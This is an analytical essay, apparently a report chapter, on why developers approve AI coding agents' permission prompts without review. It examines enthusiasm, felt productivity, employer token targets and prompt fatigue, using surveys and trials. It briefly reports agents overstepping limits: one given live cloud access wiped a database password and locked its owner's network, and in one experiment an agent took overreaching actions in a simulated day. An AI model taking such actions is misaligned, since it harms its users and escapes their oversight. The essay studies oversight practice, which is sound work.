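A study of financial advice comes closer to separating liking from a belief in competence. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. They then rated their cognitive trust, which is confidence that the adviser is competent and reliable, and their affective trust, which is confidence based on its apparent warmth and goodwill. They also rated the risk of following its recommendation on a seven-point scale.

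The affect heuristic predicts that warmth toward an adviser will make the advice seem safer, while the competence argument predicts this only for belief in the adviser's ability. The results fit the competence argument better. With other factors held constant, each extra point of cognitive trust (belief in ability) went with a risk rating about a third of a point lower, and each extra point of affective trust (warmth) went with a rating about a tenth of a point higher. The second association was barely statistically significant in one analysis and was not significant once the researchers accounted for financial knowledge, so the safest reading is that warmth did not make the advice seem less risky.

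Reani and colleagues write in their abstract that both kinds of trust reduce perceived risk, but their regressions support this only for cognitive trust. They varied how human the adviser seemed by giving it a photograph or a picture of a computer, a human name or a code, and a friendly or mechanical style. These changes had no clear direct effect on either kind of trust. The links between trust and perceived risk are therefore correlations, and people may have trusted the adviser more because they already thought the investment was safe.

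Liking the adviser may also have led people to think it was competent. The two kinds of trust correlated at 0.45, so people who found the adviser warm also tended to find it capable. If its warmth made it seem capable, and therefore safe, liking would still have lowered perceived risk indirectly. This indirect effect would not show up in the analysis, which held cognitive trust constant.

Affective trust in an adviser also differs somewhat from what developers feel about a coding agent. A developer can be thrilled by what an agent gets done without thinking of it as warm or caring. Participants also judged the risk of an investment that the adviser recommended, while a developer judges the risk of what the agent itself might do. The study weakens the idea that any good feeling makes an AI system look safe, but it leaves open whether excitement about speed does so.

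### The missing experiment

An experiment on coding agents would have to change how developers feel about the agent without giving them new information about its competence. Everyone could do the same tasks in a disposable copy of a project, with a scripted agent that produces identical work. Half would get each result immediately and half would have to wait. The researchers would tell everyone that a random server queue sets the wait, so the speed wouldn't seem to reflect the agent's competence. They would then ask participants how much they liked the agent, to confirm that faster results made it more enjoyable.

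The researchers would also vary the evidence about reliability by showing half of each speed group a record with few past errors and the other half a record with many. Everyone would then estimate the chance of a harmful action and the size of the loss. Next, they would choose a permission mode and answer a series of prompts, one of which would include a dangerous command. The researchers would need to give both speed groups the same amount of time for this last part, or those who had waited might approve more just because they were in a hurry.

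If developers are only making sound inferences, their estimates should change with the error record but not with the waiting time. Lower estimates among those who got fast results would point to the affect heuristic, especially if they also expected a smaller loss. The fast group might instead grant more permissions while rating the danger the same, in which case enthusiasm would be leading people to accept more risk without changing how much risk they see.

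The experiment would need to be fairly large. Efendic and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people in each condition to detect a shift in ratings, and detecting a difference in a single decision to approve or refuse a dangerous command would probably require more. Giving half of the participants a deadline to test the prediction about haste would double the number of conditions.

No one appears to have published an experiment that changed developers' feelings about an agent and then measured the permissions they granted. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) varied whether people saw positive or negative media coverage of robots that work alongside humans in production. With positive coverage, people weighed risk and benefit separately when judging the robots' overall value, so a large benefit could make up for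 a large risk. With negative coverage, the influence of each depended on the other. People with a good impression of a technology may therefore still see its risks and decide that the benefits outweigh them. But the study measured opinions about robots, and participants did not have to grant a robot access to anything.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured the permissions people gave an agent during a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which overreached. People who approved actions one by one said yes to 40.3% of the overreaching actions in their prompts. People who had written their own rules beforehand said yes to 66.8%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because those rules also determined which actions reached a prompt. The experiment varied the method of approval but didn't vary how participants felt about the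 agent. Researchers could use the same simulated day to test the affect heuristic by first giving some participants a reason to like the agent that is unrelated to its reliability.

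## What developers say they fear and what they approve

In surveys published in 2026, many developers say they are very worried about what agents could do, and many know of cases where something went wrong, yet they often approve agents' actions without close review. If enthusiasm worked mainly by making an agent look safe, as the affect heuristic predicts, developers who approve actions without looking would see little danger. The surveys suggest that this is true of only some of them.

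### Which answers the researchers kept

*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports the most detailed of these surveys, which Wu and colleagues ran over five weeks in August and September 2026. They received 583 submissions, 492 through social media posts and referrals (mainly on LinkedIn) and 91 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept only 203 of these. Participants could earn $6, and paid surveys with open links tend to attract careless and fake responses.

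They removed 122 submissions for clear faults, including 43 duplicates, 27 with failed attention checks and five from self-identified bots or language models. They then dropped 251 from the social media group that took less than 13 minutes. Pilot testers had needed a median of 24 minutes, and completion times in this group formed a fast cluster and a slow one, which met at about 13 minutes. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses and removed seven. They kept 87% of the Prolific submissions and 25% of the others.

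This strictness probably made the answers more reliable, but it may also have changed who was in the sample. Someone who rushes through a questionnaire may rush through permission prompts too, so the time limit could have removed some honest but hasty developers.

About half of the remaining 203 used agents every day, and they had typically used them for a year. Nearly half worked with sensitive data, and 38% worked on production systems, the live software that customers depend on. Many of them therefore had something to lose if an agent made a mistake, unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

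### Worry and approval in the same sample

Wu and colleagues asked developers how concerned they were about harms that agents might cause. They found that 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaks of personal data, and the same share about leaks of secrets such as passwords. The share was 64% for both agents with excessive permissions and insecure code, and 62% for unsafe commands.

Developers also reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The figures for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The 64% includes developers who gave one of these answers for only one type as well as those who did so for all seven.

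The same developers seem to approve several types without review. If the answers were independent, even a rate of 21% for every type would mean that 81% of developers approved at least one type without review. The actual figure is 64%, so unreviewed approvals must be concentrated in part of the sample.

Since 68% were very concerned about leaked secrets and 64% often approved something without close review, at least 32% must have done both. But only 21% often approved the reading of secrets without close review, and they could all come from the 32% who were not very concerned about leaks. Wu and colleagues don't report how many developers were in both groups, or whether the most worried approved fewer actions.

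More concerned developers were more likely to follow certain privacy practices, such as removing sensitive details before giving an agent its instructions, but the researchers found this link in only 11 of the 72 combinations of concern and practice. They also tested 80 combinations of concern and safeguard and found no significant link in any of them.

Approving an action without close review can be reasonable. A developer may have seen the same test command fifty times, or may be running the agent in a container with nothing valuable in it. The researchers therefore treat unreviewed approval as a habit rather than a mistake. They didn't ask about allow rules, which let routine commands run without a prompt, so developers who had set them up would be answering about a riskier set of prompts than those who had not.

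### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Some developers might approve actions quickly because they check everything at the end. About half of the sample said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This small gap could easily be due to chance, but the groups were also too small to rule out a moderate difference.

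Reviewing an agent's code afterwards can't replace reviewing its actions. A colleague or an automated test may still catch a fault in code that is waiting for review. But a command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger has done its harm by then, and it may leave no trace in the code.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. But most commands don't come with a diff, so developers who inspect diffs may just be people who like to see what is going on.

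### Developers who know of an incident approve more

Of the 201 developers who answered a question about incidents, 147 (73%) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with a password written into it. They were more likely than others to approve actions without close review:

| Developers | Often approved at least one type without close review | Did not | Share | Odds |
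|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of an incident or worrying practice | 103 | 44 | 70% | 2.34 |
| Reported none | 20 | 26 | 43% | 0.77 |

Developers who knew of an incident were 1.6 times as likely to approve without close review as those who didn't, and their odds of doing so were about three times as high (the paper reports an odds ratio of 3.02, where 1 would mean no link). The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. George, Stead and Ganti (2020) explain in *What's the Risk* that an odds ratio above 1 overstates the difference in probability when the outcome is common.

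Heavier use could explain why developers who know of incidents approve more actions without close review, since people who work with agents all day have more chances to hear of incidents and more prompts to approve. But when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, and for how they were recruited, the odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76. If 43% of the unaware group approve without close review, that ratio corresponds to about 68% of the aware group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.32 to 5.78, or from about 50% to 82% of the aware group, so the link is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

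The adjustment didn't include the number of prompts each developer met, and two daily users can differ enormously in this. A calculation called the E-value shows how much such a missing factor would have to matter. For a common outcome, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio as an estimate of the ratio of probabilities, which gives 1.66. The E-value is then

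**1.66 + √(1.66 × 0.66) ≈ 2.7**

For the number of prompts to explain the whole link between knowing of an incident and approving without close review, developers who knew of an incident would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to meet many prompts, and meeting many prompts would have to make unreviewed approval about 2.7 times as likely. For example, 30% of developers with few prompts and 81% of those with many would have to approve without close review, even after accounting for how often they used agents. That is a large effect, so the number of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole link. But if both factors were about 1.6, that would be enough for the confidence interval to include no link.

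Reverse causation is possible, because developers who approve actions without review may cause incidents and so learn about them. A developer who approves everything is more likely to find a password in her own published code, and "worrying practice" is broad enough to include things she has done herself.

Health researchers have the same difficulty. Reuter and Renner (2011), in *Who Takes Precautionary Action in the Face of the New H1N1 Influenza?*, note that perceived risk can lead people to protect themselves, but people who take more risks should also feel more at risk if they judge their situation accurately. A single survey mixes these two effects, which work in opposite directions. Reuter and Renner separated them by asking people about swine flu and then recording who came to collect a free bottle of hand sanitiser over the next four days. People who felt more threatened, concerned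 and worried were more likely to come, so worry can lead to precaution even when a single survey might not show it.

However, only 55 of the 629 participants collected the bottle, which was free and required just a trip to a university office.

A developer who learned from an incident might also have become more careful but still approve many actions unread. If she used to approve nearly everything unread and now does so "often", she still counts among the 103. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. The odds ratio therefore doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes developers careless.

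The survey covered only current users, so it would have missed any careful developers who gave up on agents after hearing of an incident. Their absence would raise the share of less careful developers among those who knew of one. Suppose that 100 developers know of an incident and that 43 of them often approve without close review, as in the unaware group. For departures alone to raise that share to 70%, about 39 of the 57 careful developers would have to quit while all 43 others stayed. Some may well have quit, but departures on that scale seem unlikely when agents are so widely used.

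The association was also in the same direction in both recruitment groups, although some estimates for the social media group were too uncertain to rule out the absence of a link. Part of the association could also come from people who tend to tick many boxes and choose high ratings. The result did not change when Wu and colleagues removed the 12 developers who gave the same answer for all seven types of action.

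Heavier use and reverse causation probably each account for some of the difference. But even if they accounted for all of it, aware developers would only be as careful as everyone else, and nothing in the survey suggests that they are more careful.

### The actions developers say they would never allow

Salerno and colleagues asked more directly how people handle permission prompts. Of the 107 survey participants who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Participants could choose more than one answer. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

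People don't always describe themselves consistently. In another part of the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 22% of the participants claimed close attention without saying that they read requests carefully. Some of them may have meant that they check one important detail, since 31.8% said they look at the file named in the request and 25.2% at the command or title. Others may have overstated their care when asked a general question and answered a specific one more honestly.

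Participants evidently see some actions as more dangerous than others. Many said they would never grant certain permissions: 61.7% ruled out access to sensitive data, 58.9% access to email and other personal information, 56.1% administrator rights over the machine and 23.4% deletion. Most (76.6%) also said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. Wu and colleagues similarly found that reading secrets was the action developers were least likely to approve without a close look.

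But such a limit protects a developer only if the agent has to ask before crossing it. Almost all of the participants were more willing to grant read-only access, yet reading is how an agent gets hold of a secret. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read project files without a prompt, and those files may contain passwords. In bypass mode, the agent takes most actions without asking, so the developer has no chance to refuse them.

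People who want to approve an agent's actions don't always decide well when prompted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an experiment in which one group set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. During the simulated day that followed, the agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group, 133 of which the participants had approved.

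These participants had no software background and weren't risking their own money or files, so the numbers don't carry over to developers. The experiment is still useful beside the surveys because it recorded what people did, whereas a questionnaire given before the simulated day would have shown a group keen to stay in control.

### Some developers hand over more of everything

Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The other 70.3% includes individual preferences for particular activities and measurement error.

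Enthusiasm could make developers differ in this way, but so could skill, an employer's rules and the kind of project. Some people also tend to choose higher numbers on any scale, which would look like a difference in autonomy. The researchers point out that tools may add to the pattern, because many apply one permission setting to a whole session or project.

Wu and colleagues found no sign, across 110 combinations of activity and safeguard, that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with stronger safeguards. These developers also tended to approve more actions without close review, in 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or cause other serious harm, reported more such approvals than the other developers for six of the seven types of action.

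In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied which developers accept more autonomy. They asked 448 developers at Microsoft to describe in their own words where they did and did not want AI in their work. Three AI models then sorted the answers into five levels, from no AI to AI that decides and acts alone, and two researchers checked a sample. In 74% of the answers, the developer wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect, while in the other 26% the developer would let it go ahead without approval.

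Developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, as did those who were more comfortable taking risks. A standard deviation measures how far people typically differ from the average. For each standard deviation of extra risk tolerance, the odds of letting AI go ahead without approval were 1.46 times as high, which would raise a 26% chance to roughly 34%. The odds ratio for AI experience was 1.29, which would raise the same 26% chance to roughly 31%.

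The link with risk tolerance is directly relevant to low perceived risk, because two people can agree about how dangerous an agent is and still make different choices if one of them minds the danger less. But the developers described what they would like over the next one to three years, and nobody recorded what they approved. Agents were also much less capable at the time of the survey, which a companion paper, *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), dates to July 2025.

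The developers were also less willing to let AI make decisions in work they identified with, and more willing when the work was demanding. The odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were about a third as high for mentoring, communication and similar work as for programming. Wu and colleagues found only a tiny effect of activity, perhaps because they asked about the autonomy developers actually grant. Developers may distinguish between tasks in principle but use one convenient setting for all of them.

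### Whether people who enjoy agents approve more

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 72% of developers agreed that agents made coding more enjoyable, which is close to a measure of enthusiasm. The same developers also described their approval habits, but the paper does not report whether those who enjoyed agents more approved more actions without close review.

The published totals don't show whether developers who enjoy agents review their work less closely. With 72% enjoying agents and 64% often approving without close review, the share who did both could be anything from 36% to 64%, and would be about 46% if the two were unrelated. The data could therefore fit a strong link, no link, or a tendency for people who enjoy agents to be more careful. Wu and colleagues could find out which is true from the answers they already have, although a link wouldn't show which caused the other.

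About a quarter of the developers sampled agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work.

The Microsoft survey measured technophilia, or liking technology for its own sake, which is similar to enthusiasm. It had almost no association with the autonomy developers accepted. For letting AI go ahead without approval, the odds ratio was 1.06 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.45). The top of that range is about the same as the estimate for risk tolerance, so the results don't rule out a fairly large association.

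In *What Needs Attention?*, Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft in early 2024. Those who enjoyed technology for its own sake had stronger intentions to use generative AI, and this association was slightly larger than the one for risk tolerance. Enthusiasm may thus lead developers to use AI tools without making them give up control, as with the developers in the 2025 Stack Overflow data who liked AI but avoided agents.

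Enthusiasm could still have an indirect effect if enthusiasts use AI more and using it more makes them accept more autonomy. The analysis of accepted autonomy would miss this effect because it compared developers with the same amount of AI experience. A general fondness for technology is also different from delight with a particular agent that has just finished a day's work in an hour.

### Seeing the danger and approving anyway

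In the survey by Wu and colleagues, at least 32% of developers were very worried about leaks but still often approved something without close review. More than half knew of an incident or worrying practice and also often approved something without close review. Low perceived risk, in the sense of being unaware of the dangers or not taking them seriously, therefore can't fully explain these approvals.

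A narrower version of the idea could still be right. Wu and colleagues asked how concerned people were, which is a feeling, rather than how likely or severe they thought the harm would be. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* distinguishes reasoned estimates of risk, feelings about it and a more intuitive sense of being vulnerable, and reports that these are only moderately correlated. A developer might be very concerned about agents that leak passwords and still think the agent on her own project almost certainly won't.

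People often make this kind of exception for themselves. In October 2009, as swine flu cases were rising in Germany, participants in Reuter and Renner's study rated an infection as fairly serious but thought they were less likely to catch it than an average person of their age and sex. If developers do the same, liking an agent could lower the danger they see in the next command while leaving their general worries unchanged. Researchers would have to ask about that command when the prompt appears, since a questionnaire about the past month can't show what a developer thought at that moment.

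Developers also give reasons for approving code that have little to do with how dangerous an agent seems. Half the sample agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. One developer, who showed no enthusiasm for the agent but kept using it, complained that it created more work than it saved and added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

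## Felt productivity and the price put on interruptions

A developer can stop reading an agent's permission prompts while still considering the agent as dangerous as ever, because the work the prompts interrupt has come to feel more valuable. Pausing to read a command seems to hold up much more when the agent is getting through a day's work in an hour than it does on a slow afternoon. Enthusiasm could therefore lead developers to accept more risk without making them think the agent is safer, which would fit the surveys in which worried developers approve actions anyway.

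### When an hour feels worth twice as much

In the earlier invented example, ten minutes of prompts a day cost the developer $10. Her expected loss without them was $20, so she had to catch half of the dangerous actions to break even.

Suppose she is so pleased with the agent's speed that an hour now feels worth $120 instead of $60. The prompts then seem to cost $20 a day, and the share of dangerous actions she must catch to break even becomes

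**c = w·t ÷ (p·L) = $20 ÷ $20 = 100%**

Even a perfect reader would only break even, so she has a reason to switch the prompts off even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed. The careful reader, who catches 80% and saves $16 a day, breaks even when her time feels worth $96 an hour, only 60% more than before.

Interruptions can also take more time than the reading itself. If she answers 20 prompts a day and needs 30 seconds after each to pick up her train of thought, the prompts take 20 minutes including reading, a real loss of $20 at the old rate. Anthropic reports a 25% rise in merged work among auto mode users. If removing the prompts caused that rise, the prompts were taking up far more than ten minutes a day.

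More work doesn't have the same effect. An agent that takes twice as many actions will probably produce twice as many prompts and twice as many chances of an accident, so both sides of the rule double and the decision stays the same.

Researchers could distinguish this explanation from the affect heuristic by offering developers a sandbox that takes no time to use. A developer who sees little danger has little reason to want it, but one who sees the danger and resents interruptions should welcome it. She is wrong to value her time more highly only if she overestimates what she gains from the agent.

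### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known test of whether developers can judge that gain. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude models from the first half of 2025.

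Developers in one study forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. AI raised the time by 19%, yet after the study the developers still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts in economics had forecast a 39% cut, and those in machine learning 38%.

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. A developer who believed AI had cut her time by 20% would think the task needed about 149 minutes without it, so she would believe she had saved about 30 minutes when she had lost about 19.

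The slowdown result is now dated. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had high standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The confidence interval was also wide, from 2% to 39% slower. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant here, because they had just done the work and still thought they had been faster when they had been slower.

Developers can also underestimate their gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on a well-defined task, in which participants estimated their gain at about 35% but had gained more.

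### Measured gains in 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another, invited back from the first trial, was torn because "I really like using AI!" They may have been reluctant because they expected to be faster with AI or because they enjoyed the work more with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

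Larger studies count finished work instead of timing tasks. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, and counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted. Engineers who were using either tool in early January merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than a model based on non-users predicted. The gain did not clearly fade, whereas an earlier study of Cursor found a gain that had disappeared by the third month.

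The engineers chose whether to use the tools, so some may have started because they had a lot of code to write. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect. This suggests that the analysis works, but a busy January could still explain the result. They also note that a merged change isn't necessarily valuable, and that their employer sells AI coding tools.

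Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Among those who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases (versions packaged for users) by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work humans still do, such as reviewing code and launching products. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use.

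A permission prompt holds up both the agent and the developer. If the code will wait for a human reviewer anyway, a few minutes of idle time for the agent make almost no difference. But the developer's attention may be more valuable than before, because human work is now the scarce resource. Developers annoyed that the agent has stopped are probably overestimating the harm, but they have a better complaint if they could have spent the time reviewing code.

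### Felt gains against measured ones

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI to do unimportant tasks quickly, such as making a polished dashboard for a minor project.

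METR suspects that even the value estimates are too high. Seven respondents reported a tenfold or greater gain on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

The choice of measure can reverse the careful reader's decision. The table assumes that the value of her hour starts at $60 and rises in proportion to each gain, while the prompts still save her $16 a day.

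| Measure | Gain | Value of an hour | Daily cost of prompts | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt speed (METR survey) | 3 times | $180 | $30 | Off |
| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 2.8 times | $168 | $28 | Off |
| Felt value, highest median (METR survey) | 2 times | $120 | $20 | Off |
| Felt value, lowest median (METR survey) | 1.4 times | $84 | $14 | On |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 times | $78 | $13 | On |
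| Merged pull requests (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | 1.24 times | $74.40 | $12.40 | On |

A developer sees commits pile up while the agent works, so they may shape how fast she feels she is working. Releases are closer to what her employer can use.

The productivity gains developers feel probably still exceed the measured ones on average, but the evidence is indirect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of productivity research, found that self-reported and vendor-reported gains were the highest and independently measured gains the lowest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. But these studies looked at different people and measured different things. METR knows of only one study that compared field results with the same developers' estimates, its own trial of early-2025 tools.

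By contrast, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers surveyed in August 2025 reported an average productivity gain of 50% (Anthropic, 2025). Merged pull requests per engineer had also risen by 67% when the company's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. However, the number of merged pull requests can rise faster than useful output, and Anthropic sells Claude Code.

### The pleasure of going fast

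Steve Yegge, a software engineer who builds tools for running many agents at once, has said that one of his favourite things is to give his agents "more and more permissions and freedom" to see how far he can push their productivity (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave one agent access to his live systems on Google Cloud, and it wiped a database password and locked his network.

Yegge evidently saw the danger by the time he wrote this, since in the same passage he called running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid" and advised it only for people willing to take such risks. His account suggests that he took the risk more because he valued speed than because he underestimated the danger, although he may have thought differently before the accident.

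Armin Ronacher, an open-source maintainer, described a similar pleasure in *Agent Psychosis* in January 2026. He didn't sleep when he first got hooked on Claude, and he spent two months building tools, many of which he hardly used. "You feel productive, you feel like everything is amazing," he writes, adding that people who spend time only with other enthusiasts get no outside check on that feeling. He still considers agents a huge boost to productivity. But a developer loses almost nothing by interrupting work on a tool that nobody will use, even if the loss seems large at the time.

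The staff Anthropic interviewed were also enthusiastic, especially about building prototypes quickly and running several pieces of work at once. Yet more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, and engineers described checking Claude's output, particularly when the stakes were high. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) similarly found that experienced developers generally enjoy working with agents but still plan and supervise the agents' work.

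*State of Agentic Coders* (Burk, 2026) reports that 54% of respondents felt excited about the pace of AI adoption, based on 199 valid responses to a survey that ran from January to March. Excitement about the pace of adoption isn't the same as liking a particular agent.

### Flow and the urge to keep going

Psychologists call deep, effortless absorption in a task "flow." Immediate feedback helps people reach it, so a permission prompt that delays the next result may disrupt flow as well as take time.

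*Good Vibrations?* (2025) draws on interviews and social media posts about vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and read little of the code. Vibe coders reported flow and joy, and found reviewing generated code tedious. One said letting the agent approve everything automatically made prototyping very fast. Another found it "sort of intoxicating" to hand over decisions that a programmer normally has to make, and permission prompts return some of those decisions to the programmer.

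Many of the same people adjusted to the stakes, vibe coding weekend projects and personal tools but warning against doing it with passwords or safety-critical systems. The researchers deliberately didn't count how common each view was, and people who post about vibe coding may be unusually keen on it or annoyed by it.

Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of the software company Rootly, told Axios in *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026) that agents "operate like slot machines", because a prompt sometimes gets work done and sometimes fails miserably. Yegge has called AI-powered coding "genuinely addictive", according to LeadDev, a publication for software engineers. If people keep going to see the next result, any pause before it will feel like a big loss, whether or not the result is worth much.

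Spektor (2026) surveyed 305 developers who used AI coding tools at least weekly for *The AI Coding Addiction Report*. Of these, 67% said they get pulled into "just one more loop", and 43% had kept coding with AI after hours when they had meant to stop. The report classed the 41% who agreed with at least three of four signs of compulsive use as "hooked", but that is not a clinical diagnosis. Coddy Tech, which ran the survey, teaches people to code and may benefit from worries about dependence on AI. The published results don't connect compulsive use with permission settings.

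*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) recorded the brain activity of 11 people during two 20-minute sessions each. In one session, participants used GitHub Copilot Chat, which mostly proposed changes for them to apply, and in the other they used Cursor's agent, which edited the files itself. With the agent, a signal associated with motivation stayed near neutral, even when people worked on their own projects. Mental load was, if anything, higher than with the chat tool.

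This is weak evidence against the accounts of flow. Only five participants used the agent on their own projects, and the headset failed for two of them. Twenty minutes in a laboratory is also very different from a night spent on a favourite project. The study is still relevant to delegation, because people who used the agent on unfamiliar code and the chat tool on their own project reported more trust in AI than those with the reverse pairing. Trust may therefore grow without much excitement, although the groups were tiny.

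### Pressure without delight

Employers can also make developers less willing to accept interruptions. Many companies track AI use in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. An agent waiting for approval uses almost none, so a developer whose standing depends on her token count has a reason to switch off approval prompts even if she dislikes the agent.

Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse* that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies burned tokens to meet such targets. One Microsoft engineer did so out of fear rather than vanity, according to a summary of Orosz's reporting in The Pragmatic Engineer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had told employees "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026.

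Amazon said it would not judge performance by token counts, but several employees suspected it would and felt enormous pressure, according to a Financial Times report cited in IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* Some ran the company's AI on irrelevant tasks to raise their numbers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Amazon and Meta had later dropped their internal tracking. By October, Amazon was advising engineers that more AI use doesn't necessarily mean better work, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*.

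Leaderboards can also push hesitant developers to experiment with agents, which DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, lists as a potential benefit. These developers would add to the usage figures without being enthusiastic about agents.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers were more likely to try Copilot CLI when people around them used it. If more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had recently used it, an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were about 3.2 times as high as if nobody had. The odds were 1.8 times as high if the engineer's direct manager used it. But similar people tend to work together, so these engineers might have tried it without anyone's example. The study also tracked who started using the tool, not how much they let it do unsupervised.

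Fear of falling behind can come from outside the workplace. Social media was the top source of pressure in Burk's survey. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said on a podcast that he gets "extremely nervous" about unused tokens near the end of the month and rushes to use them up. Axios describes this as an effort to keep up with everyone else, though it would look like pure enthusiasm in a usage log.

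Developers' enjoyment of coding agents is often hard to separate from pressure to produce more. Half of the developers in Spektor's survey said their employer now expected more output because of AI. Those classed as hooked were also much more likely to credit AI with a raise (29% against 5%), so some may have stayed up late because it helped them earn more. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, an engineer whose early delight with Claude Code turned to regret told Newport that careful review is easy to "blow off" when everyone is trying to work ten times as fast. Features he had built with the agent crashed his company's product twice.

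A company that drops a usage target could help separate the effect of pressure from that of enthusiasm. If pressure was keeping permission prompts off, some developers would probably turn them back on, while those who love the speed would probably leave them off. Amazon could have compared its engineers' permission settings before and after it dropped its target, but no such comparison appears to be public.

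### Measuring all three in the same people

No published study appears to have measured enjoyment, estimated time saved and permissions granted in the same developers. The survey by Wu and colleagues covered enjoyment and unreviewed approvals. In its 2026 survey, METR asked about productivity gains and the permissions people give their agents, but it had not analysed the permissions answers when it published the results in May. It also asked how much pay respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%, which could reflect pleasure, usefulness or fear of falling behind.

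A new survey that covered all three would still leave cause and effect unclear, because developers who skip the prompts may really save more time. An experiment could avoid this problem by timing developers on tasks with and without AI, then telling a random half how much time they had actually saved. Developers who learned that they had overestimated their savings should then think they lose less by being interrupted, while their enjoyment of the agent and their view of its dangers might stay much the same. If they turned more of the prompts back on than overestimators who weren't told, felt productivity would have been part of the reason the prompts were off.

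## Why repeated prompts lose attention

Developers can stop reading an agent's permission prompts simply because there are so many and almost all are harmless, even if they dislike the agent and are in no hurry. Repetition is therefore the main alternative to enthusiasm as an explanation for why developers approve prompts without looking. If repetition alone is enough, their feelings about the tool may hardly matter.

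### Habituation and approval fatigue

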